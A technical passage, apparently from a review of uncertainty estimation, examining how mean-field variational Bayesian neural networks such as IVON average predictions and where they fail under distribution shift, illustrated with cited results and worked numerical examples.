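Using few samples makes the average noisy. The four probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.35. If that holds for the whole posterior, the standard error is 0.17 for an average of four draws and 0.04 for an average of 64. Wieczorek and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy with a 50-layer residual network trained with IVON on ImageNet. The mean network classified 77.2% of the images correctly, compared with 76.4% for two samples and 76.9% for four. With 64 samples, Shen and colleagues found a small gain over the mean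 network for the same design, from 77.3% to 77.5%.

Because minus the logarithm is a convex function, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the averaged prediction can never exceed the average NLL of the sampled networks. If the first class is correct in the example, the averaged prediction has an NLL of 0.49, and the four networks have an average NLL of 0.73. However, the averaged prediction can have a higher NLL than the mean network. In the ImageNet experiment of Wieczorek and colleagues, averaging two samples gave an NLL of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the mean network, whereas Shen and colleagues obtained 0.869 by averaging 64 samples, compared with 0.884 for the mean network.

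### Disagreement and the entropy of the average

A similar argument applies to entropy, which is a concave function of the probabilities, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph lies below the graph. The entropy of an average prediction is therefore at least as large as the average of the individual entropies. If two networks give one of two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their entropies are 0.325 and 0.611 nats, which average 0.468. Their averaged prediction of 0.6 has an entropy of 0.673 nats.

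Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give names to the two parts of the predictive entropy:

$$\underbrace{H\bigl[\mathbb{E}_q\,p(y\mid x,w)\bigr]}_{\text{predictive entropy}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\,H\bigl[p(y\mid x,w)\bigr]}_{\text{expected entropy}}+\underbrace{I(y;w\mid x,D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The expected entropy measures how uncertain the sampled networks' individual predictions are, on average. The mutual information is the rest of the predictive entropy and measures how much the networks disagree. It equals the average KL divergence from each network's prediction to the averaged one, so it is zero only if all the networks give the same probabilities. The table compares the unfamiliar input with two familiar ones.

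| Input | Sampled probabilities | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.90, 0.40, 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.669 | 0.369 | 0.300 |
| Familiar and clear | 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.227 | 0.221 | 0.006 |
| Familiar but ambiguous | 0.64, 0.62, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 0.001 |

The unfamiliar and the ambiguous inputs have the same average and the same predictive entropy, but for different reasons. Smith and Gal's example of an ambiguous input is a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. More training data would not remove this kind of uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the weights, and the mutual information is meant to capture it. *Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025) interprets the mutual information as the expected change in the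 weight posterior, measured by KL divergence, from learning the label of x. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses it to choose which inputs are worth labelling.

Neither part of the predictive entropy can be negative, so low predictive entropy implies low disagreement, as measured by mutual information. Smith and Gal note a consequence for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake. If the alteration makes the averaged prediction confident, the mutual information is also small, so disagreement cannot reveal the alteration.

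On real networks, expected entropy and mutual information are hard to separate. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) computed both on ImageNet for twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in the training set and the networks know less about them, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Mutual information was also often not the best measure for detecting corrupted images.

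Calibration does not depend on the split, because ECE, NLL and the Brier score are all computed from the averaged probabilities, which are identical for the unfamiliar and the ambiguous input. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) describes the entropy of those probabilities as the most widely accepted measure of a classifier's total uncertainty, but also cites work that found it inadequate for text generated one word at a time.

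### Logit variance as a temperature

For two classes, a short formula shows how uncertainty about the weights lowers confidence. Suppose the logit a has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance s². This is exactly true if only the last layer's weights are random and Gaussian. If all the weights are random, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, approximate the network by a linear function of its weights around the posterior mean. The mean m is then the mean network's logit. For a mean-field posterior the variance is

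$$s^2(x)=\sum_i d_i(x)^2\,\sigma_i^2$$

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of weight i and dᵢ(x) is the derivative of the logit with respect to that weight. The standard deviations are the same for every input, but the derivatives are not, so each input has its own s².

The prediction is the average of sigmoid(a) over this Gaussian, which has no exact formula. Kristiadi and colleagues use an approximation from the early 1990s that replaces the sigmoid with the function Φ(λa). Here Φ(u) is the probability that a random number z from a standard Gaussian is below u, and the constant λ = √(π/8) gives the two curves the same slope at zero. Φ(λa) is then the probability that a − z/λ is positive. Since a and z are both Gaussian and independent, a − z/λ is Gaussian as well, with mean m and variance s² + 8/π. It is positive with probability Φ(m/√(s² + 8/π)), and turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives

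$$p(y=1\mid x,D)\approx\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right)$$

For a mean logit of 3, confidence falls as follows:

| Logit variance s² | Divisor √(1 + πs²/8) | Confidence | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.953 | 0.191 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 0.867 | 0.393 |
| 16 | 2.70 | 0.752 | 0.560 |

Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, checked formulas of this type against simulation for means between −10 and 10 and variances up to 256. The relative error stayed below 2% with a fitted constant of 0.368 in front of s² instead of π/8 ≈ 0.393. Daunizeau's derivation, which matches the variances of two distributions, gives 3/π² ≈ 0.304. The choice matters little here. For m = 3 and s² = 16, the confidence is 0.752 with π/8, 0.758 with the fitted constant and 0.775 with 3/π².

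The divisor works like a softmax temperature, but unlike the single T of temperature scaling, it differs from input to input and rises with the variance of the logit. Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, call this an "adaptive, data-dependent temperature". Such a temperature can change which inputs get the highest confidence. Suppose one input has a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 16, and another has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.5. The mean network gives the first input a higher confidence, 0.95 against 0.88. After averaging, the first falls to 0.75 and the second only to 0.86. With two classes, no single temperature can reverse their order, because it divides every logit by the same number. The order matters for selective prediction, in which a classifier answers only when its confidence is high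 enough. Wieczorek and colleagues similarly point out that methods that rescale all variances by one number can improve calibration but don't change the order of the inputs.

The formula's divisor is never below 1, so averaging cannot raise the mean network's confidence, even if that network is underconfident. In binary classification, the formula also never changes the predicted class, as with temperature scaling.

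With more than two classes the approximation becomes rougher. Lu and colleagues write the probability of class k in terms of sigmoids of the differences between its logit and each of the others, and replace every sigmoid by its average. In their simplest version, which ignores the variance of the other classes' logits, class k receives

$$p_k\approx\text{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{m_1,\dots,m_K}{\sqrt{1+\pi s_k^2/8}}\right)$$

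Each class thus has its own temperature, and the results need rescaling to add up to 1. Lu and colleagues expect the formula to work best when one class is much more probable than the others, since the softmax then behaves like a sigmoid. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) lists three approximations in the derivation: replacing the averages, ignoring the variances and using the two-class formula. Most implementations avoid all three by sampling. Others carry means and variances through the layers in a single pass.

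### Why the variance should grow away from the training data

If s² were the same for every input, model averaging would do no more than temperature scaling. It can help under distribution shift only if s² is larger for unfamiliar inputs.

We can expect this because weights with little effect on the training loss keep nearly the width of their prior, and they may still affect the logit of an unfamiliar input. For example, a classifier's last layer might receive two features from the layers below. The first varied a lot in training, so its weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second was zero for every training image, so its weight had no effect on the loss and still has the prior's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1.

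For a familiar input with feature values 3 and 0, the mean logit is 3 and the variance is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which gives a confidence of 0.95. An unfamiliar input with values 3 and 4 has the same mean logit because the second weight's mean is zero, but its variance is 0.09 + 16 × 1 = 16.09, which lowers the confidence to 0.75. The mean network gives both inputs a confidence of 0.95. The sampled networks classify the training images equally well and differ in their predictions only for the new input, because some have a large positive second weight and others a large negative one.

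Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, describe a similar case, a logistic regression in which one feature barely varied in training. Its coefficient cannot be separated from the intercept using the training data, so low and high values of the coefficient are both plausible. They also point out that a new input does not change the posterior in a standard Bayesian neural network. Any extra uncertainty about that input must therefore come from weights that the training data left undetermined. Their method makes the prior depend on the new input as well.

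### Why confidence levels off below 1

Kristiadi and colleagues examined inputs arbitrarily far from the training data in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Multiplying an input by a growing number δ eventually takes it into an outermost region, where the logit grows linearly with δ. An ordinary network's confidence therefore approaches 1 for almost any input scaled this way, even a meaningless one.

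With Gaussian weights, the standard deviation of the logit grows in proportion to δ too. Once both are large, the 1 under the square root no longer matters and δ cancels:

$$\frac{\delta m}{\sqrt{1+\pi\delta^2 s^2/8}}\;\longrightarrow\;\sqrt{\frac{8}{\pi}}\;\frac{m}{s}$$

For an input that starts with a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 4, confidence rises from 0.867 to 0.916 and stays there. The mean network's confidence goes from 0.953 to 1. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a limit below 1 exists whether the whole network is random or only its last layer. For a random last layer with mean weights μ and covariance Σ, they showed that

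$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty}\text{confidence}\;\le\;\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda_{\min}/8}}\right)$$

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the variance of the weights in the direction that the data determine best.

A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. In the two-feature classifier, the length of μ is 1 and λ_min is 0.01, so the bound is sigmoid(16), or 0.9999999. Confidence approaches this bound as the first feature grows without limit and the second stays at zero. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, attribute the problem to how slowly the variance grows. Confidence would fall to chance if the variance grew as the cube of the distance, but in a network with finitely many units it grows only as the square. They add a random function, equivalent to infinitely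 many ReLU units, whose variance grows as the cube and is negligible near the training data.

In their first paper, Kristiadi and colleagues measured the average confidence of several classifiers on images of random noise multiplied by 2,000. The Bayesian versions used Laplace approximations instead of variational inference, but the theorems hold for any Gaussian distribution over the weights. The "diagonal" version treats all weights as independent, as mean-field variational inference does. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

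| Training data | Chance | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% |
| SVHN | 10% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 27.5% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 17.4% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 5.9% | 41.5% |

Temperature scaling made almost no difference, because an enormous logit divided by a constant is still enormous. The last-layer method failed on MNIST, where its limit was evidently close to 1.

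These results probably make the Bayesian methods look better than they are. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain the network was on unscaled noise images, but fitted temperature scaling only to ordinary validation data. They warn that a larger prior variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the last-layer method lowered average confidence on ordinary test images from 96.3% to 76.4% without changing the predicted classes.

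The differences were smaller on real photographs. When the CIFAR-10 network classified SVHN images, which belong to none of its classes, average confidence was 62.5% for the ordinary network, 54.6% after temperature scaling and 45.9% with the last-layer method. The probability that a random CIFAR-10 image received higher confidence than a random SVHN image was nearly the same for all three, at 95.8%, 96.1% and 96.4% in the same order.

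### When a shift leaves the variance low

The theorems assume binary classification, piecewise-linear networks, Gaussian weights and the two approximations behind the sigmoid formula. Transformers fall outside them because softmax attention is not piecewise linear. The most restrictive assumption is that shifted inputs can lie arbitrarily far from the training data. Real images have pixels of limited brightness, so a blurred scan or a photograph from a new camera can only be a limited distance away. For such inputs, nothing guarantees that s² rises. It can even fall if the shift weakens the features. For example, halving every feature in the last layer halves the mean logit and cuts the variance from random last-layer weights to a quarter.

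Distance is also an imperfect guide to error. Slavutsky and Blei describe a logistic regression with a single feature, which stays accurate on extreme values absent from training if the training data lie near the decision boundary, but does badly near the boundary if the training data lie only at the extremes. Good calibration requires s² to grow where accuracy falls, which may not be where the distance is greatest.

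The earlier layers of a network can map unfamiliar inputs to the same features as training inputs, which *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) calls feature collapse. If only the last layer is random, inputs with identical features have identical m and s², so the shift has no effect on either. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not rewarded the network for separating dogs from cats, and their features overlapped heavily. A detector based on distance in feature space scored 0.537 at recognising the dogs as unfamiliar, where 0.5 is chance. For calibration, the harmful case is a shifted image whose features fall among those of the wrong class, because the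 sampled networks then agree on a wrong answer. Randomness in the earlier layers may help, since the derivatives with respect to those weights can differ even when the final features are the same.

More training data can also remove the disagreement. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives that, for a correctly specified model, mutual information eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. Suppose the second feature in the two-feature classifier was 0.02 in training instead of zero. Each example adds p(1 − p) times the squared feature to the curvature for that weight. If p(1 − p) is 0.1, 50,000 examples add 2, and the weight's variance is 1/3. With 50 million examples, they add 2,000, which reduces the variance to 0.0005 and raises the confidence for the unfamiliar input with values 3 and 4 from 0.85 to 0.95.

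That rise is justified if the logit depends linearly on the second feature all the way up to 4. The training data contain no evidence about this, and the posterior is computed on the assumption that it does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues show the effect in a regression model with a fixed number of features. In a gap in the training data, the model's uncertainty was wide after 1,000 examples and had almost vanished after a million. Li and colleagues found something similar with a last-layer Laplace approximation on three ImageNet classes. As the training set grew, the approximation's ability to detect unfamiliar images fell towards that of an ordinary network.

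Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021), in *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, tested inputs that lie beyond the training data in a direction the data already cover. They trained networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, then mixed an image of each, giving the one a share t and the zero a share 1 − t. Values of t between 0 and 1 blend the two digits, and values outside that range exaggerate the difference between them beyond anything in the data. All the methods gave uncertain predictions for an even blend. When t was outside the range 0 to 1, the Bayesian networks gave confident predictions, while a Gaussian process, which compares each new input directly with the stored training inputs, gave uncertain ones.

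The two-feature classifier behaves the same way when its first feature grows and the second stays at zero. The posterior is narrow for the first feature's weight, so m grows much faster than s. Liu and colleagues trained one Bayesian network with mean-field variational inference and another with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that follows the exact posterior more closely, and both were confident. The independence assumption therefore cannot be the only cause, although it also causes failures in the gaps between clusters of training data.

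## Where mean-field posteriors and their training go wrong

### Confidence in the gaps between clusters

Suppose that the training data form two separate clusters. Networks drawn from the exact posterior all fit both clusters, but they can take many paths between them, so they should disagree most in the gap. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that a mean-field Gaussian sometimes cannot represent this disagreement. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Let p and q be inputs on opposite sides of the origin, on a line that passes through it, and let r be an input on that line closer to the origin than either. For every mean-field Gaussian over the weights, the network's output f then satisfies

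$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le \mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

The same bound holds along any line that crosses, at a right angle, the plane where one input feature is zero.

If the output f is the logit of a two-class classifier and its variance is 0.09 at both clusters, as it was for the familiar input in the two-feature classifier, its variance in the gap cannot exceed 0.18. By the sigmoid formula, model averaging then lowers a confidence of 0.953 in the gap to no less than 0.948.

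The bound comes from the independence of the weights. With the first layer's weights held fixed, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs ψᵢ(x) plus a bias b, and the variances of independent terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\psi_i(x)^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

Each squared ReLU output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises like a parabola on the other. Such functions are convex, and so is their sum, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those points. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and cancel the variance at the clusters while leaving it high between them. Random first-layer weights add a part that is not convex, but Foong and colleagues show that it has a similar limit.

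*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) illustrates the problem with two ReLU units and two data points. For predictions to be uncertain between the points, the sampled functions must bend in different places, and their slopes must vary with the bends to keep fitting the points. A mean-field posterior samples the weights independently, so any randomness that adds uncertainty in the gap also worsens the fit at the data.

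The bound holds for every mean-field Gaussian, so changing the optimiser or prior cannot remove it. Monte Carlo dropout is more restricted, because its variance is convex everywhere if it does not drop inputs. The exact posterior does not seem to have this defect. On a small regression problem with two clusters of data, Foong and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and a Gaussian process, the infinite-width limit of the network, both gave a much larger variance in the gap than at the data, whereas mean-field variational inference was as confident in the gap as at the data.

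### Whether depth solves the problem

Foong and colleagues also proved that the bound disappears with a second hidden layer. A mean-field Gaussian can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function. But training did not find these solutions. In the gap, the standard deviation from variational inference was often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when Foong and colleagues started training from a distribution whose mean and variance already matched a good reference, minimising F(q) removed the uncertainty in the gap. They conclude that the objective is at least part of the cause.

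Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, are more optimistic about deep networks. Without activation functions, a network's layers multiply into a single matrix, and the entries of this product can be correlated even if the original weights are independent. For example, two entries in the same row of a product AB both depend on the same row of A. With three layers, any two entries can be correlated. Farquhar and colleagues partly extended this result to piecewise-linear activations. They also proved that a regression network with two hidden layers and unlimited width can match almost any predictive distribution with independent weights. They caution that variational inference may not find such a solution, because a close match requires very small variances, which the KL term penalizes.

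Their experiments support the argument better for weights than for predictions. Using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of about 1,000 weights, they measured how much worse a Gaussian fits one peak of the posterior if it ignores correlations. The gap was large in shallow networks and almost vanished in deeper ones. They also judged published ImageNet results for SWAG with and without correlations to be similar, which is fair for accuracy but less so for calibration. A 161-layer network had an ECE of 0.046 with independent weights and 0.020 with a low-rank covariance, and a 152-layer network had 0.057 and 0.028. On an 18-layer network, VOGN's mean-field posterior had a lower ECE than a method with correlated weights (0.029 against 0.080), but the two methods also train the network differently.

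Later toy examples show some uncertainty in the gap between data clusters. In Farquhar (2022), *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a one-layer mean-field network showed little of it, and a three-layer one showed a significant amount, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Shen and colleagues also plot an example where IVON is uncertain between clusters. This single plot shows that the missing uncertainty is avoidable, but not how close IVON comes to the exact posterior.

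It is unclear how much this matters for image classifiers. Foong and colleagues consider the failure most relevant to data with few dimensions, since in high dimensions few new inputs lie between training examples. The failure did affect results on a 14-dimensional ship propulsion dataset, where a model repeatedly chose the example with the highest variance to label next. After 50 choices, a mean-field network with one hidden layer had a test error of 0.94, against 0.15 when it chose at random. With four hidden layers the errors were 0.31 and 0.32, so choosing by variance did about as well as choosing at random. A Gaussian process had an error of 0.04 when it chose by variance and 0.12 when it chose at random.

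### Overpruning

The KL penalty can also switch off parts of a network. Trippe and Turner (2018), in *Overpruning in Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, trained a mean-field network with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units to predict Boston house prices. After training, 39 of the units no longer affected the predictions because the posteriors over their output weights were concentrated near zero. The posteriors over their incoming weights had returned to the prior. During training, F(q) fell steadily, while the NLL on the training data first fell and then rose, a sign of underfitting.

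A unit in this network has 13 incoming weights, one for each input feature, and one output weight. If all 14 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the unit's KL penalty is 14 × 1.93 = 27.1 nats. If the unit is switched off, its incoming weights match the prior and add no penalty. Its output weight must still be narrow, because a wide one would pass the noise from the incoming weights on to the predictions. An output weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01 adds 4.1 nats. The unit is therefore worth keeping only if it lowers the total training loss by more than 23 nats.

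Trippe and Turner generated data from a known network and started training at its true weights, but many units still switched off, so poor optimisation does not explain the pruning. The effect was weaker with 100 examples than with 5, as expected, because the total loss grows with the number of examples and the penalty does not. A more flexible distribution did not help either. On six small regression datasets, the most consistent variational method gave all weights a fixed variance, which makes this kind of pruning impossible.

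Pruning allows the network to be compressed. Blundell and colleagues removed 98% of the weights of a digit classifier, and its error rose only from 1.24% to 1.39%. Trippe and Turner nevertheless regard pruning as a shortcoming, because with little data a Bayesian method should be unsure about most output weights instead of confident that they are zero.

Under distribution shift, that misplaced confidence removes disagreement among the sampled networks. In the two-feature classifier, the posterior over the unused feature's weight stayed wide, so the sampled networks disagreed about the unfamiliar input. A pruned unit, by contrast, does respond to the training data, and variational inference silences it by giving its output weight a narrow posterior around zero. The sampled networks then all ignore the unit on every input, including inputs where it might have mattered.

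### Very wide networks

Widening a network can make the penalty dominate completely. In *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) proved that, for regression networks with one hidden layer of K units, the mean prediction of mean-field variational inference goes to zero as K goes to infinity, whatever the training data. The exact posterior instead approaches a Gaussian process that fits the data. The proof assumes a prior variance of 1/K for the output weights, so that the spread of the prior's predictions does not depend on the width.

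1. Setting q equal to the prior makes the KL penalty zero and gives an expected loss that does not depend on K. The best q cannot have a higher F(q) than this, so its KL penalty stays below some constant B at any width.
2. The penalty includes K/2 times the sum of the squared output-weight means. That sum is therefore at most 2B/K.
3. The incoming weights must share the same budget. An odd activation function, such as tanh, averages to zero under the prior, so the limit on the incoming weights also limits how far the hidden units' average outputs can move from zero, summed over all units.
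4. The mean prediction is the sum, over the hidden units, of the mean output weight times the average hidden output. The limits in steps 2 and 3 keep it below a constant times B/√K.

Making the network four times as wide therefore halves the bound. Coker and colleagues saw the same trend in networks of 125 to 32,000 units on small datasets, one of which contained 27 winning paces from Olympic marathons. The predictive variance also moved towards the prior variance, but was still far from it at the largest width. The later version of the paper, *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2022), includes networks with 4,096,000 hidden units.

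Step 3 fails for most image classifiers because they use ReLU units, whose average output under the prior is positive. Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) proved in *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks* that q also collapses to the prior for ReLU networks and for the cross-entropy loss. However, their proof assumes that the network's output is the plain average of its hidden units' contributions, which shrinks each unit's influence faster than the scaling used by Coker and colleagues.

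Both proofs hold the number of training examples fixed while the width grows, so they do not show that a network of ordinary size will ignore its data. Shen and colleagues trained a network with 26 million weights on 1.3 million images with the full KL penalty, and it was more accurate than the same network trained with AdamW.

### One region of good weights

The posterior of a deep network has many peaks, and a Gaussian can match only one shape of peak at a time. Some peaks are copies of others, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their weights, changes the point in weight space but not the function. Missing these copies does no harm. Other peaks correspond to networks that fit the training data about equally well but make different predictions on new data. A Gaussian that covers only one of these peaks leaves out the disagreement between those networks.

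The direction of the KL divergence favours a q that fits a single peak of the posterior. The divergence averages over weights drawn from q, so it heavily penalises a q that puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Suppose the posterior for one weight consists of two equal Gaussian peaks with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −5 and 5. A q that matches one peak and ignores the other has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of about 3.3 nats, because much of its probability falls in the region between them, where the posterior has almost none.

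Farquhar and colleagues describe variational inference as essentially mode-seeking, and they deliberately restricted their Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples to one mode. Their results on depth therefore do not address variational inference's failure to capture multiple modes.

One remedy is to fit several Gaussians. In Multi-IVON, Shen and colleagues trained IVON five times independently and averaged the predictions. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this lowered the NLL from 0.219 to 0.179 but raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.029. The averaged predictions were probably underconfident, because a single IVON posterior was already well calibrated and averaging lowers confidence. An earlier version of Multi-IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods on how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which the organisers had computed on hundreds of specialised processors.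 This is good evidence that several Gaussians can come closer to the exact posterior than other practical methods, but fitting five requires five times the training.

### The posterior temperature

The setting λ in IVON controls the balance between the data and the prior. Shen and colleagues write the variational objective as

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\bar\ell(w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)$$

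where ℓ̄ is the average loss per training example. With λ equal to the number of examples N, this is F(q). With λ = 10N, every example counts as if it had occurred ten times. The ratio τ = N/λ is the posterior temperature, which is unrelated to the softmax temperature. A τ below 1 gives a "cold" posterior, concentrated on weights that fit the training data well, and a τ above 1 gives a "warm" one.

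If Bayesian inference worked as intended, τ = 1 should be a good choice. But when Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled from the posteriors of deep networks in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, the averaged predictions at τ = 1 were worse than those of a single network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Cold posteriors did better. Wenzel and colleagues considered their sampling accurate enough and suspected that the prior caused the poor results at τ = 1.

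Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and traced the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Bayes' theorem gives no obvious rule for how many examples the copies of one image should count as. If they count as a single example, the data may get too little weight, and a cold posterior corrects this. Osawa and colleagues addressed the same problem by multiplying the dataset size N by 10 for CIFAR-10, which amounts to τ = 0.1. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior...*, found that augmentation could produce the effect but was not necessary for it, and that a poor prior could also produce it.

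This dispute concerns the exact posterior. Lowering τ has a separate benefit in mean-field inference because it weakens the KL penalty that causes overpruning and collapse. Coker and colleagues suggest that this may be part of why cold posteriors help. Huix and colleagues argue that in very wide networks the penalty must be rescaled according to the ratio of training examples to hidden units, or q will either stay near the prior or overfit. But they warn that the resulting q does not concentrate as the data grow, so it no longer approximates the usual posterior and its uncertainty should be interpreted cautiously.

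Lowering τ also affects confidence on shifted data, and the size of the effect depends on how the prior is treated. IVON sets σ² = 1/(λ(h + δ)). If δ, the weight decay, stays fixed, raising λ tenfold divides every variance by ten, even for weights that had no effect on the training loss. In the two-feature classifier, the logit variance of the unfamiliar input then falls from 16.09 to 1.61, and its confidence rises from 0.75 to 0.91. If the prior stays fixed, δ shrinks as λ grows, so the variance of the second weight remains 1 and the confidence stays at 0.75. Both versions give almost identical predictions for the familiar input, so they would be hard to distinguish using a validation set of familiar data.

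Shen and colleagues raise λ above N when fine-tuning on very small datasets. They report that too small a λ can make training unstable, and that too large a λ shrinks the posterior until it offers little benefit.

### Fragile training

Part of the difficulty in training comes from the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussians. Farquhar points out that almost all their samples lie on a thin shell far from the mean, which he compares to a soap bubble. With 272,000 weights and a standard deviation of 0.0063 for each, a sampled network is about 3.3 units from the mean network, and this distance varies by only about 0.0045 from sample to sample. Gradients at such scattered points are noisy. Farquhar proposes a modified distribution, the radial Gaussian, whose samples do not concentrate on a shell.

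IVON is sensitive to h₀, the starting value of its curvature estimate, which sets the initial width of the posterior. Shen and colleagues varied h₀ for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The initial standard deviations below follow from their formula for σ with 50,000 training images and a weight decay of 0.0002.

| h₀ | Initial standard deviation | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 2.303 | 0.003 |
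| 0.005 | 0.062 | 82.8% | 0.561 | 0.110 |
| 0.05 | 0.020 | 91.7% | 0.278 | 0.060 |
| 0.5 | 0.006 | 92.7% | 0.217 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 92.3% | 0.261 | 0.033 |

The network with the lowest ECE learned nothing and, like a model that always outputs the class frequencies, gives every class about the same probability. Among the networks that did learn, ECE varies more than fifteenfold, while accuracy hardly changes between an h₀ of 0.5 and 5. Tuning h₀ for accuracy alone could therefore give poor calibration. Shen and colleagues recommend values between 0.01 and 1, but in this experiment 0.01 gave an ECE of 0.102.

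The starting value h₀ matters so much because its influence on IVON's curvature estimate decays slowly. With β₂ = 0.99999 and 200,000 training steps, h₀ still has a weight of about 14% in the final estimate. A smaller β₂ would make its influence decay faster, but Shen and colleagues report that values such as 0.9999 can make training unstable.

In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 seeds when training an 83-weight network on a regression problem with 200 examples, using all of them at every step. The hyperparameter search covered 160 combinations, of which only 26 reached a reasonable training loss. It did not include a β₂ above 0.9999, and the chosen weight decay of 0.1 was 500 times the value Shen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. The experiment is good evidence that IVON can be unreliable on very small problems, but weaker evidence about large classifiers.

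Shen and colleagues leave it to future research to explain why IVON works badly with batch normalisation. One possible cause is that batch normalisation records average activations during training, under noisy weights, and reuses them at prediction time with different weights.

### Random weights in only part of the network

Several of these problems would shrink if fewer weights were random. The proof by Foong and colleagues that two hidden layers are enough uses almost no randomness. In their construction, the second hidden layer has two units, one that computes the desired mean and one that computes the square root of the desired variance. The second unit's output weight has mean 0 and variance 1, and every other weight has a variance close to zero. A single random weight can therefore give a network any continuous variance function.

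Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need to Be Fully Stochastic?*, generalised this idea to partially stochastic networks, in which only some weights are random. They proved that a network with n outputs needs only n random biases to represent essentially any predictive distribution. In experiments on eight datasets with four kinds of inference, making all the weights random brought no systematic benefit.

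Partly random networks also need less memory, and they may avoid the collapse seen in very wide networks. Coker and colleagues note that a network whose first layer is random but fixed from the start does not collapse, because extra hidden units then add no penalty for the incoming weights.

Which layers are random still matters under distribution shift, because randomness in the last layer alone does not help against feature collapse. Also, a proof that a suitable network exists does not mean that training will find it. In the construction by Foong and colleagues, the second unit must have a large output wherever the network should be unsure, including regions without training data. The training loss depends on the unit's output only at the training examples, so minimizing it does not directly make the output grow elsewhere.

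## Results on unshifted data

Mean-field posteriors can give good probabilities on unshifted test data despite these weaknesses. The most extensive evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who trained the same image classifiers with IVON, AdamW and SGD.

### IVON against standard optimisers

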